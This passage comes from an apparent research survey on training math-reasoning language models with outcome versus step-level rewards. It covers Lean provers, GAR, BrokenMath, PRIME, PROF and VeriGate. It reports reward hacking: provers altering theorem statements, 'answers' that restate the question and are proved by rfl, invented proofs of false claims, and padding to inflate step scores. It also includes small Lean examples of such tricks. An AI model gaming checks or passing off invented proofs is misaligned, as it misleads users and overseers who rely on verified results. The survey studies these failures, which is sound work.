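Kim and Yun give an example of valid but useless tactics from their own trained model, which attempted a problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad. The problem concerns functions *f* on the integers that satisfy

*f*(2*a*) + 2*f*(*b*) = *f*(*f*(*a* + *b*))

for all *a* and *b*. The task is to prove that *f* is either 0 everywhere or has the form *f*(*z*) = 2*z* + *c*. The model substituted nine particular pairs of numbers for *a* and *b*, simplified the resulting equations, and then called `omega`, a tactic that settles questions of linear arithmetic about integers. It failed because the remaining goal was a claim about an unknown function at every integer, which `omega` cannot handle.

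The substitutions were all valid, so they got the smaller penalty of −0.05, and only `omega` and the steps after it got −0.1. But the plan was already wrong, because checking a few numerical cases in this way could not prove the general claim, even with a better final tactic. Lean's error log shows which step was invalid, but the mistake that made the proof unworkable may have come much earlier.

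Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, tried to reward the quality of steps more directly. Their main system, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, writes a proof, reads Lean's error messages and revises the proof if it failed. Training used a reward for success or failure and a smaller one for following the required format. In a side experiment, they added one of three bonuses, which a proof could earn only if Lean accepted it:

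- **Tactic count.** This was meant to favour short proofs. The formula they print adds the number of tactics to the reward, though, which would favour long ones.
- **Automation.** This was the average "power" of the tactics used, according to a table that rates tactics such as `ring` and `linarith`, which can replace many manual steps.
- **State change.** This rewarded a tactic for the share of open goals that it removed.

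Ji and colleagues ran the experiment with Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B, which proved 63.1% of MiniF2F with 32 attempts before training. Training with the plain reward raised this to 68.4%. Adding the tactic-count bonus gave 69.2%, the automation bonus 68.0% and the state-change bonus 67.2%. MiniF2F has 244 test problems, so these three scores differ from 68.4% by two, one and three problems, and the paper reports no spread for the differences. Ji and colleagues write that they had "not yet obtained favorable results" from such rewards, but they still consider the idea worth exploring.

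The state-change bonus comes closest to measuring usefulness, but the number of open goals is a crude measure. In the short proof of *q*, `apply hpq` replaces the goal *q* with the goal *p*. The number of open goals stays at one, so this essential step would earn nothing, while the routine `exact hp` would earn the full bonus. A tactic that splits a hard goal into two easy ones would also earn nothing.

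This side experiment doesn't contradict Kim and Yun's results. Its bonuses ranked successful proofs by style or efficiency and gave no information about failed ones, whereas Kim and Yun's marks differ between tactics only in failed proofs. Every tactic in a successful proof gets the same mark, even if it was unnecessary. This could teach a model to pad its proofs, but average proof length stayed stable during training.

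Leanabell-Prover-V2 benefited more from reading Lean's error messages than from receiving bonuses based on them. The version based on Kimina-Prover proved 64.7% of MiniF2F with its first drafts and 68.4% after one round of revision. Part of this gain comes from having a second try at each problem where the first draft failed.

A language model could also judge whether a step is useful. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), a critic model scores each proposed step from 0 to 100, based partly on whether the step makes the main theorem easier to prove and whether it repeats earlier steps. Such a critic could give low scores to the nine substitutions, even though Lean accepts them. But its scores can be wrong, so using them as rewards would give up the certainty that made Lean attractive as a judge of steps.

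### More proofs, but no sounder ones

Lean rejects invalid proofs regardless of the reward used in training. Kim and Yun's model therefore produces more accepted proofs after training, but they are no sounder than those accepted before. For STP-Lean on MiniF2F with 64 attempts, the marks on individual steps add about three proved theorems to the roughly 141 that whole-proof training reaches. In question-answering terms, coverage rises a little, while the accuracy of accepted proofs was already as high as it could be. That accuracy concerns the formal statement, so it also depends on the prover leaving the statement unchanged.

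The benefit for someone who cannot run Lean is less clear. The results count theorems with at least one accepted proof among 32 or 64 attempts, so they do not measure how often a single attempt is valid. If only one of 64 attempts at a theorem is valid, a reader given one at random will almost always get an invalid proof. The scheme also does not teach the model to recognise its own failures. The model always produces a proof, with no stated confidence or option to abstain, even though all 64 attempts fail for about 41% of MiniF2F.

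## Provers that change the statement, disprove it or leave it unresolved

Lean checks a proof against the statement in the file, which may not be the claim a reader cares about. The prover may have changed the statement, or the person or model that translated the problem into Lean may have made a mistake. The statement may also be false, in which case no proof exists. A whole-proof reward counts a proof of a changed statement as a success, and it gives 0 both for a false statement and for a true one that is too hard for the prover.

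### Proving an easier theorem

Many provers write out the whole Lean file, including the theorem, so they can change the task. A prover that failed to find the short proof of *q* could add *q* to the assumptions:

```
theorem modus_ponens (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hpq : p → q) (hq : q) : q := by
  exact hq
```

Lean accepts this file, although the new theorem is trivial.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) found in *GAR* that training can make such changes more common. In each round of their method, one model combines pairs of existing problems into 1,024 harder ones, another translates these into Lean, and a prover attempts each theorem 16 times. The model that combines problems gets a higher reward for theorems the prover rarely solves, but none for those it never solves. The provers reason at length before answering and can correct their own mistakes. Wang and colleagues think this ability also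 leads the provers to simplify a statement and prove the simpler version.

Goedel-Prover-V2, an open prover with 8 billion parameters, was trained with and without a penalty for altering statements. Without the penalty, the share of theorems whose statement it altered in at least one of 16 attempts rose from 43% at the start to 74% at the fourth step. With the penalty, the share stayed below 40% throughout. These figures count theorems, not individual proofs. If every attempt had the same chance of altering its statement, a chance of about 8% per attempt would produce the 74%.

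The penalty halves the reward for a proof, from 1 to 0.5, if the prover altered the statement. The model that combines problems also loses reward in proportion to the share of proofs that alter its statement. Wang and colleagues removed both penalties at once, so we can't tell from the comparison which one matters more. They chose a mild penalty because they expected a strict ban to also suppress useful self-correction.

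The method uses GRPO and divides by the standard deviation, which can cancel this penalty as it cancelled the penalty for lone wrong answers. Suppose Lean accepts four of 16 attempts at a theorem. The table assumes that failed proofs earn 0, which the printed formula leaves out, and that theorems solved only in altered form stay in the training set.

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage if two of the four accepted proofs altered the statement | Advantage if all four did |
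|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, original statement | 1 | +2.33 | – |
| Accepted, altered statement | 0.5 | +0.90 | +1.73 |
| Failed | 0 | −0.54 | −0.58 |

When some attempts prove the original theorem, altering it is clearly worse than proving it, though GRPO still makes alteration more likely. When every accepted proof alters the statement, each gets +1.73, the same as with no penalty. This happens on theorems that the prover can solve only by changing them, where the incentive to alter is strongest. The penalty can therefore limit alterations but should not be expected to eliminate them.

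On MiniF2F, the share of statements that Goedel-Prover altered at least once in 32 attempts rose from 24% to 27% after training with the penalty. For DeepSeek-Prover-V2, the share rose from 7% to 13%.

Both models proved more theorems, counting any proof of an altered statement as wrong. Goedel-Prover went from 77.9% to 80.3% of MiniF2F, a gain of six theorems, and DeepSeek-Prover went from 70.5% to 74.2%, a gain of nine. But these gains come from the whole method, including the increasingly hard training problems. Wang and colleagues report only the alteration rate for the run without penalties, so the penalty's own effect on proof success is unknown.

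### Answers that restate the question

A prover can also leave the statement intact but avoid solving the problem, if it has to supply the answer and simply restates the question. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "find all real *x* such that *x*² = 4". The useful answer is the set containing 2 and −2, but a prover can instead answer "the set of all *x* such that *x*² = 4". In Lean, this might look as follows.

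```
theorem solutions : {x : ℝ | x ^ 2 = 4} = {x : ℝ | x ^ 2 = 4} := by
  rfl
```

When a problem asks for a value, a model can give the problem's own expression as its answer and prove it correct with `rfl`, the tactic that proves that a thing equals itself. The proof is valid, so a whole-proof reward gives it full marks, and reinforcement learning can teach the model to answer this way. Comparing the answer with a reference answer would prevent this, but one isn't always available.

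Lin and colleagues prevent this by restricting the form of the answer. Their prover receives a Lean statement with an empty slot and a list of candidate answers from another model. It may propose its own answer only if every candidate is an integer or a finite decimal, and the new answer must be one too, since a number like 3 cannot restate a condition. As a result, the prover cannot propose an answer missing from the list when any candidate is a fraction, set or formula.

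The prover writes one proof for all the candidates and lists the values for which it predicts Lean will accept that proof. During training, Lean checks the first two values on the list.

| Output | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong format, altered statement or forbidden placeholder | 0 |
| Valid output, but no listed value passes | 0.1 |
| One listed value passes | 1 |
| Two different listed values pass | 2 |

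An altered statement earns no reward here, whereas Wang and colleagues still give half. Before training, the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Kimina-Prover often altered the statement, and Lean accepted a proof for only 8% of the statements in five attempts. The trained version reached 36% when Lean also checked every candidate. The model therefore learned to prove more theorems under the strict rule, but it had also learned from about 5,000 worked examples, so the result doesn't show how much the rule itself contributed.

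The list is a simple form of self-assessment, since it predicts Lean's verdict. The reward does little to make the list honest, because it does not penalize listed values that fail. After reinforcement learning, nearly every output contained a list, but only about 30% of outputs had a listed value that Lean accepted. The predictions are useful for choosing what to check, but a reader who did not run Lean could not rely on them.

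### Two accepted answers

The reward of 2 for two passing values is meant to expose mistranslations, since a problem with a single answer should not have two. In one example, 12 candies are shared among children who get 4 each, and the question is how many children there are. The Lean version left out the 4 and required only a number that divides 12, so proofs pass for both the correct answer, 3, and the wrong answer, 6.

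If a problem has only one answer, a faithful formal statement of it cannot be provable for two different values. Two accepted values therefore show that the translation is faulty, without anyone having to judge its meaning. The model can earn the extra point for a second value only when the statement is faulty, so the bonus does not encourage wrong answers on faithful statements. It does reward the model for listing a wrong answer on a faulty statement, which is useful only if the system then flags the statement instead of returning the answer.

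Lin and colleagues tested this on statements that three openly available models had translated from competition problems. Their provers found an accepted proof for 46% of the statements and two accepted values for 5.4%, so about one in eight statements with an accepted proof was demonstrably wrong. Across all their runs, they flagged 225 statements. Two language models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, compared each with the original problem, and both classified 187 as unfaithful. Both classified another 17 as faithful, but switched to unfaithful when told that two values had passed. This switch is weak evidence, because the follow-up question suggested the expected answer.

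The test gives only a lower bound on the number of faulty statements, because a faulty statement may admit exactly one answer that happens to be wrong. A stronger translator produces fewer faulty statements. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the statements, the test flagged 1.8% of problems, and only about 1% of the answers that Lean accepted differed from the reference answer.

### Proofs of false theorems

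In the cases so far, the intended problem has had a correct answer, but a user may also ask for a proof of a false statement. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) measured how often language models go along with such a request in ordinary mathematical prose.

The dataset began with more than 600 problems from 2025 competitions. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, used the official or community solutions to write false but plausible versions, which an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist reviewed. One original problem was to find all functions on very large integers that satisfy a certain equation. The false version was to prove that a nonzero solution exists, when there is none. The final set has 504 problems, including 321 that require proofs and 183 that come from problems with a final answer.

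GPT-5-mini then sorted the responses into four classes, and agreed with human labels on 95% of a sample of 250:

- **Ideal.** The model disproves the statement and recovers the original theorem.
- **Corrected.** It recovers the original theorem without disproving the false one.
- **Detected.** It recognises that the statement is false but doesn't recover the original.
- **Sycophant.** It misses the flaw and invents a proof.

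A "corrected" response solves a different problem from the one in the prompt, much as the provers that Wang and colleagues penalise do. Petrov and colleagues do not count such a response as sycophantic, though they say telling the user is better. Altering a false statement can be helpful if the response discloses the change, but it is misleading when the user goes on believing the original.

The best of the ten models, OpenAI's GPT-5, invented a proof for 29% of the false statements, and the worst, DeepSeek-V3.1, did so for 70%. These scores date from October 2025, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The next table shows the share of invented proofs for four of the models. Its last two columns split the proof problems by whether the model could prove the original theorem, as judged by another language model.

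| Model | All problems | Proof problems | Original solved | Original not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.0% | 38.9% | 21.5% | 47.7% |
| Grok-4-Fast | 40.0% | 42.8% | 34.6% | 46.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 33.7% | 43.0% | 42.4% | 43.2% |
| Grok-4 | 43.4% | 44.6% | 41.0% | 45.6% |

Petrov and colleagues conclude that models accept false statements more often when the problem is too hard for them. The pattern is clear for GPT-5 but barely visible for gpt-oss-120b. Lack of ability can't fully explain this, because even GPT-5 "proved" about one in five false versions of theorems it could prove correctly. Fine-tuning on selected examples and changes at inference time substantially reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it.

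### Disproofs that Lean can check

Lean would reject all these invented proofs, but a rejection doesn't show that the theorem is false. To show that, the prover has to prove the negation. For example, it can disprove "every prime number is odd" by showing that 2 is prime and even.

A prover cannot learn this if only whole proofs of the given statement are rewarded, because every attempt at a false statement gets 0. Wang and colleagues leave out theorems that the prover never solves, which would include any false ones that their model composes. Rewarding disproofs as well would give the prover a training signal on false statements.

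*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness developed at Meta, a program that gives a model tools and keeps it working. It lets existing models submit a proof or, for tasks that allow it, a disproof. The model edits a Lean file, sees the errors after each edit and submits the file to a separate checker. The checker compares the result with the original statement, so the model cannot pass by altering the theorem. After a rejection, a language model summarises what happened and another round begins.

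The harness ends with a result only if Lean has checked a proof or a disproof. If the budget runs out first, the problem stays unresolved. The instructions are also meant to keep a failed attempt from becoming a claim about the theorem. The model must not give up because a problem is open, and the summarising model must record the particular obstacle without repeating that the problem is impossible. Unverified mathematical claims must appear in the summary as the prover's beliefs rather than as facts.

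Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on 236 targets marked as open in Formal Conjectures, a collection of research conjectures written in Lean. h1 settled eight of them. It also disproved several statements that turned out to be mistranslations, including a version of the Poincaré conjecture with a missing hypothesis. That disproof was correct for the Lean statement, but the actual conjecture has been proven. A checked disproof, like a checked proof, therefore applies only to the formal statement, which may differ from the intended one. These disproofs were still useful because they exposed errors in the Lean statements, and most of those errors have since been fixed.

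h1 involved no training. Its results come from giving general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol detailed instructions and a way to submit disproofs. On six open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, one attempt with those instructions did better than six attempts with a one-line prompt. The two prompts differed in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules on disproofs. It is also unknown whether rewarding disproofs in training would make a model better at recognising false statements.

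### When the search finds nothing

A failed proof search is very little evidence that a statement is false unless the prover usually succeeds on true statements. Suppose a candidate answer has a 70% chance of being right, and a prover finds proofs for 30% of right answers and no wrong ones. After a failed search, the chance that the answer is right falls only to 62%. If the prover found proofs for 95% of right answers, a failed search would lower that chance to about 10%.

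Current systems can fail to prove an answer for many reasons unrelated to whether it is true. In *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) explain that Lean may be unable to interpret the statement, its library may lack a needed fact, or the search may run out of time. On MATH-500, a subset of MATH, a pipeline with a 7-billion-parameter translator proved at least one candidate answer for only 28% of problems. They checked these proofs by hand and found that only about 43% concerned the actual problem. Others proved irrelevant facts or trivial identities.

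Their method, CovCal, decides when to trust such a pipeline. Suppose a model answers a problem ten times, giving 1/2 six times, 3/4 three times and 2 once. Lean proves the statement for 1/2, finds the one for 3/4 well formed but unproved, and cannot interpret the one for 2. CovCal computes three quantities:

- **Typed coverage** is the share of answers that reached a well-formed Lean statement, here 90%.
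- **Proved coverage** is the share of answers with a proof, here 60%.
- **Formal margin** is the lead of the most common proved answer over its strongest unproved rival, here 60% − 30%, or 30 points.

CovCal returns the proved answer if Lean proves only one answer and all three quantities reach their thresholds. Otherwise it abstains. If the model had given 3/4 six times and 1/2 three times, the proof of 1/2 would still exist, but proved coverage would fall to 30% and the margin to −30 points. Bourigault and colleagues found that the proved answer was right 96% of the time when proved coverage was high but only 20% of the time when it was low.

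They choose the thresholds with a statistical guarantee. The main target was an error rate of at most 15% among accepted answers, with 95% confidence. They had 125 combinations of thresholds and 151 problems with known answers for calibration. One of the two methods tests every combination on those problems and requires much stronger evidence for each, to allow for the number of tests. The other uses separate problems to pick one combination, then tests only that one.

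With the 7-billion-parameter translator, the cautious method certified nothing in any of 20 random splits of the data, because too few answers were accepted. When CovCal accepted any problems, it accepted about 21%, or about 32 of 151. By a rough calculation, even if all 32 answers are correct, the cautious method can guarantee only an error rate below 22%. The single test can guarantee a rate below 9%, and it succeeded in 12 of the 20 splits, with 93% of accepted answers correct. A translator specialised for provers raised coverage to 79%. The cautious method then succeeded in 17 of 20 splits and accepted about 48% of problems, with 98% of those answers correct.

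The guarantee assumes that future problems resemble the calibration problems, and it does not cover problems on which CovCal abstains. It also applies only to the answer. An accepted answer counts as correct if it matches the reference, even when the Lean proof is a trivial identity.

CovCal's practical benefit on these problems is also doubtful. The model's most common answer, chosen without Lean, was right 91% of the time. A rule that abstained based on confidence alone answered 89% of the problems and got 97% of those right. CovCal answered far fewer problems with either translator, with similar accuracy on the problems it answered. The same kind of bound could also certify the confidence rule. Lean may help more on problems where a model's most common answer is often wrong.

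### What Z3 can say about a translation

Lean's proof search usually returns either a proof or nothing. Z3, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of constraints, can often give a more informative result. To test a claim, a user checks whether the premises are consistent on their own, then with the claim added, and then with its negation added instead.

| Premises with the claim | Premises with its negation | Conclusion |
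|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Inconsistent | The claim follows |
| Inconsistent | Consistent | The claim is false |
| Consistent | Consistent | The premises don't settle it |

If Z3 runs out of time or returns "unknown", the claim stays unresolved.

Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sequent-Prover*, trained language models to use Z3 this way. A teacher model attempted each problem several times without seeing the answer, writing constraints and revising them based on Z3's output. The researchers kept an attempt as a training example if its final answer was right and it included at least one working, nontrivial Z3 program relevant to the problem. The new models first learned to imitate these attempts, then to prefer them to failed attempts and to correct attempts with weak support from Z3. A reward based only on the final answer would have treated those weakly supported attempts as full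 successes.

The training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 85.6% to 97.0% on 37 sets of questions, ranging from logic puzzles to medical exams. It also made the model much more consistent, raising the share of problems it got right in all four attempts from 64.1% to 91.7%. A 27-billion-parameter model had little room to improve and went from 97.7% to 98.6% on the same measure.

Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that a successful Z3 run doesn't guarantee a faithful translation. In the earlier puzzle, Anya says that she and Ben are both knaves, so she is a knave and he is a knight. If a model translates her statement as "at least one of us is a knave", Z3 will correctly derive from that translation that Anya is a knight and Ben is a knave.

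The training filter would discard that attempt because its answer is wrong. But a faulty translation can also lead to the right answer, especially when there are only a few choices, as in many of the test questions. The other checks can catch a program that is empty or ignores the problem, but they can miss one that includes every premise and reverses one of them. Once the model is in use, there is no reference answer to compare against, and that comparison was the filter's best protection against a bad translation.

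## Step rewards against answer-only rewards in ordinary mathematical solutions

Most mathematical solutions are in ordinary language, which Lean cannot check directly, so step-level rewards have to come from human labels, a reference solution or a language model that judges the reasoning. The clearest evidence on whether these rewards help comes from experiments that train the same model on the same problems with and without them. Most of these experiments measure only how many final answers are correct, though a few also measure whether the steps became sounder.

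### Early work with human labels

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared feedback on steps with feedback on answers alone, using the school-level problems in GSM8K. They measured how often the final answer was wrong, and how often a solution with a right answer contained a reasoning error. Answer-only feedback led to about as few wrong answers as step feedback and needed fewer labels. But to get few reasoning errors, they needed step feedback or a learned model that imitated it. Compared with the best earlier results, their best results cut wrong answers from 16.8% to 12.7% and reasoning errors among right answers from 14.0% to 3.4%, but these comparisons don't isolate the effect of step feedback.

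An annotator labels a solution by finding the first significant error, which *AutoPRM* (2024) describes as a step that is wrong, or that rules out a correct solution unless someone revises it. Steps before the error count as correct and the rest as incorrect. Kim and Yun later applied a similar rule to Lean's error messages.

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used human step labels, released as PRM800K, to train a step scorer (also called a process reward model), which rates each step of a solution. They measured how often it picked a solution with the right answer out of many candidates, but did not use it to train the model that wrote the solutions. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* calls this scorer "much more reliable" than one trained on final answers, but adds that nobody knows how far the result extends beyond mathematics.

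Human labels are expensive, as *MM-PRM* (2025) notes, so many later scorers learn from automatic Monte Carlo estimates. A model continues a partial solution several times, and the share of continuations that reach the right answer becomes the value of the partial solution's last step.

### Rewarding right answers only when the reasoning is sound

*PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "lucky guess" for a right answer with a flawed derivation. In its example, a model finds the area of a circle of radius 2 with the formula for the circumference, 2π*r*. The result, 4π, happens to equal the area. Human annotators found lucky guesses in 16.98% of a large sample of responses to problems in mathematics, science and engineering.

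They trained two base models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, with each of two rewards. One depended only on the answer, and the other was 1 if the answer was right and the reasoning was sound, and 0 otherwise. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was the judge for both, so the rewards were meant to differ only in the check on reasoning. The judge looked for errors in every step but gave one verdict on the reasoning as a whole, which is a coarser signal than a reward for each step.

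| Test | 8B, answer-only | 8B, sound reasoning required | 14B, answer-only | 14B, sound reasoning required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 21.04% | 29.64% | 28.85% | 37.14% |
| AIME 2025 | 18.65% | 22.40% | 21.61% | 30.73% |
| Beyond-AIME | 7.94% | 10.94% | 11.27% | 18.58% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 37.18% | 45.45% | 45.17% | 50.66% |
| SuperGPQA | 26.91% | 31.00% | 41.26% | 31.60% |
| MATH-500 | 83.20% | 86.40% | 85.00% | 91.20% |
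| MMLU-Pro | 64.90% | 66.12% | 68.86% | 69.61% |
| Average | 37.12% | 41.70% | 43.15% | 47.07% |

Average accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points for the smaller model and 3.9 for the larger one. The larger model lost almost ten points on SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level questions from many subjects, although Wang, Guo and colleagues describe the improvements as consistent. They give a single figure for each test and don't report how much results varied between training runs.

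The circle example suggests why checking the reasoning could lead to more right answers. The circumference formula gives the right area only when the radius is 2. For a radius of 3, it gives 6π instead of 9π. An answer-only reward would reinforce the wrong formula on the problem with radius 2 and make the model more likely to fail the one with radius 3.

The judge was fairly lenient. It was instructed to accept the reasoning unless it found a logical, factual or calculation error, or statements that contradicted each other. If a solution contained no working, its reasoning counted as correct. On the lucky guesses in the PRIME benchmark, the judge gave the right verdict only 45.92% of the time. This figure probably understates its accuracy on ordinary solutions, because the benchmark includes only responses on which the same model gave inconsistent verdicts across eight attempts. Still, some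 lucky guesses must have earned the full reward in training.

With the smaller GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the 8B model reached 41.26% using the reasoning check, compared with 37.12% when the larger judge checked answers alone. This makes it less likely that the improvement came from a peculiarity of one judge.

All these scores measure final-answer accuracy, so they don't show whether the steps behind the extra right answers are sounder.

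### Whether the steps become sounder

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, examined the reasoning of their trained models. Their method, PROF, keeps the answer-only reward and uses a step scorer only to choose which responses the model learns from. For each problem, the model writes more responses than training will use. PROF sorts them by whether the final answer is right, then keeps as close to an equal number of right and wrong responses as it can. It keeps the right responses with the highest average step scores. One version chooses the wrong responses at random, and another keeps those with the lowest averages.

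Suppose a model writes eight responses. Five are right, and their average step scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. If PROF keeps four responses, it keeps the right ones with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 and two of the wrong ones. A lucky guess with a score of 0.3 therefore has no effect on training. GRPO then calculates the advantages from the final answers alone.

The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests. The third column shows the results when Ye and colleagues instead added the average step score to the reward.

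| Model | Answer-only | Step score added to reward | PROF, random wrong answers | PROF, low-scoring wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

The random version of PROF gained between 0.7 and 3.0 points over answer-only training. The other version did slightly worse than answer-only training on Llama, possibly because the scorer, which is related to the Qwen models, was less reliable on Llama's solutions. PROF needs extra computation to write and score the responses it discards, but on the 7B Qwen model it still did better than answer-only training when Ye and colleagues matched the total computation.

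To measure soundness, the PROF study used Anthropic's Claude to look for flaws in solutions with right answers. Before training, 26.28% of the 7B model's right answers had flawed reasoning. When PROF discarded the lower-scoring half of the right answers, it removed 65.88% of the flawed ones. Discarding half at random would have removed about 50%, so the scorer did better than chance, but not by much. These figures imply that the flawed share would fall from 26% of all right answers to about 18% of those kept.

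After training, Claude found flawed reasoning behind 8% of the answer-only model's correct answers and 6% of the PROF model's. This is the most direct comparison of soundness in these experiments, but the difference is small. Even with 1,000 audited responses from each model, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in twelve. Answer-only training alone also seems to have removed most of the flawed reasoning, although the audits before and after training may have covered different problems. Ye and colleagues caution that Claude's verdicts cannot fully replace careful human judgement.

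Their second measure used Monte Carlo estimation. On problems that both models solved, they generated eight new endings from each step. Endings from the PROF model's steps reached the right answer more often, by 9% to 37% depending on the test. But this measures how promising a step is rather than whether it is valid. The result also depends on the ability of the model that writes the endings.

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, found that a step-level reward can raise accuracy while making the reasoning worse. They trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on GSM8K without a learned scorer. Their step-level reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions that were far too long. They also tried weighted mixtures of this reward and an answer-only reward.

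They measured accuracy on all 1,319 test questions. For a sample of 45 questions, they also measured the share of solutions whose reasoning was free of contradictions, invalid transformations and unsupported jumps.

| Reward | Right answers | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.13% | 56% |
| Answer-only | 53.75% | 40% |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.30% | not reported |
| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.40% | not reported |
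| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.10% | 60% |
| Steps only | 63.73% | 22% |

The steps-only model got the most answers right, but its reasoning was valid only about half as often as that of the answer-only model. Its solutions were also longer and more likely to contain contradictions. The paper's abstract claims higher step validity for this model, but the paper's results contradict this. The model trained on a mixed reward, with 90% of the weight on steps, got more answers right than the answer-only model and had valid reasoning on about 27 of the 45 questions, compared with 18.

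The model trained with only 10% of the reward weight on steps got fewer answers right than the model trained with the answer-only reward. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the step and answer rewards conflicted. But they trained each model only once, so ordinary variation between runs could explain this result and perhaps some of the others. The step-level reward also gives the model information from the reference solution that the answer-only reward leaves out, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scoring solutions in smaller pieces.

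### How models exploit step scores

The mixed reward with 90% of the weight on steps can rank a wrong solution above a right one. For example, a wrong solution might match the reference in four of its five steps and make an error in the last, while a right solution that takes a different route might match in only two of its five steps.

| Solution | Reward for steps | Reward for answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
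| Wrong, four steps match | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.1 × 0 = 0 | 0.72 |
| Right, two steps match | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 | 0.46 |

If these were the only two solutions in a group, GRPO would make the wrong one more likely and the right one less likely. A wrong solution cannot outscore a right one when the answer has at least half the weight, because the step scores of two solutions differ by at most 1.

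But giving the answer more weight does not make step scores safe. When every answer in a group is wrong, the responses' rewards differ only by their step scores. If GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, even a tiny difference in step scores produces advantages of the usual size. The model then learns entirely from the step scores on hard problems, where those scores are least reliable.

A model can also raise an average step score by adding safe steps. A solution with four steps scored at 0.9 and a false one scored at 0.1 averages 0.74. Adding ten restatements of known facts, each scored at 0.95, would raise the average to 0.88 without fixing the error. Ye and colleagues saw this kind of behaviour when they added the average step score to the reward. Responses grew longer without control and filled with repetitive steps, and their variety collapsed. Accuracy fell below that of answer-only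 training for all three models.

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) tested a reward that ignored the answer and multiplied the step scores together. After training with this reward, Qwen2.5-1.5B got 14.2% of MATH-500 right, compared with 39.8% after answer-only training. The 7B model was much less affected, at 61.0% compared with 61.7%. The wrong solutions that the scorer rated highly tended to be longer and to repeat certain stylistic words. Adding a step cannot by itself raise a product of scores between 0 and 1, so the scorer probably favoured this style of writing.

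A second scorer, Math-Shepherd, then rated the solutions. It gave those from the model trained on step scores an average of 0.03, while the scorer used in training gave them 0.51. Fewer than 2% of the answers were right, which suggests that the model had learned to raise its score from the training scorer rather than to do better mathematics.

### Keeping the answer check in charge

VeriGate, proposed by Agrawal and colleagues, uses step scores only when every answer in a group is wrong. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, it works exactly like GRPO with an answer-only reward. Groups with only wrong answers are still common, since all eight attempts by the 1.5B model failed on 45.6% of the MATH training problems before training and on 39.9% after one pass through them.

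In these groups, VeriGate gives each step the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps. It then subtracts the group mean of these sums and divides by their standard deviation. The next table shows this calculation for a group of two wrong solutions.

| Solution | Step | Score | Sum from this step on | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | +1.70 |
| | 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | +0.27 |
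| | 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1.01 |
| B | 1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | +0.74 |
| | 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.69 |
| | 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1.01 |

The first steps have the same score, but A's gets a larger advantage because a better second step follows it. Agrawal and colleagues prove that these advantages don't change if all the sums in a group rise by the same amount or grow by the same factor. A model therefore cannot gain from a habit that affects every sum equally. But the proof does not cover padding in a single solution. If A began with a restatement scored at 0.9, that step's sum would be 2.7, the highest in the group. The gate limits this risk by using step scores only in groups with no right answers.

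The averages below, over six mathematics tests, suggest that the gate matters more than the formula for the advantages.

| Training of Qwen2.5-1.5B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer-only, GRPO | 24.8% |
| Answer-only, Dr. GRPO | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores, no gate | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, with gate | 26.7% |
| VeriGate without its gate | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

The reported improvements of about 20% for the 1.5B model and 12% for the 7B model are averages of the relative gains on each test. Average accuracy rose over GRPO by 3.0 percentage points for the 1.5B model and 1.6 for the 7B model. The 7B model's 50% relative gain on AIME amounts to one more solved problem out of 30. The 1.5B model leads Dr. GRPO by only 1.2 points, and Dr. GRPO did better on MATH-500.

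Agrawal and colleagues also report better reasoning from VeriGate, based mainly on the second scorer. VeriGate's solutions received an average score of 0.14 from it, compared with 0.03 for the model trained on the product of step scores. This is some evidence of less exploitation. But the comparison leaves out the answer-only model, so it doesn't show that VeriGate's steps are sounder than those from answer-only training.

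*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) presents PROGRS, which uses step scores in every group but adjusts them for wrong answers. It calculates the usual advantage from the final answers and adds a weighted bonus for the steps. For a right solution, the bonus is its overall step score, which combines average step quality with consistency between neighbouring steps. For a wrong solution, the bonus is that score minus the mean score of all the wrong solutions in the group.

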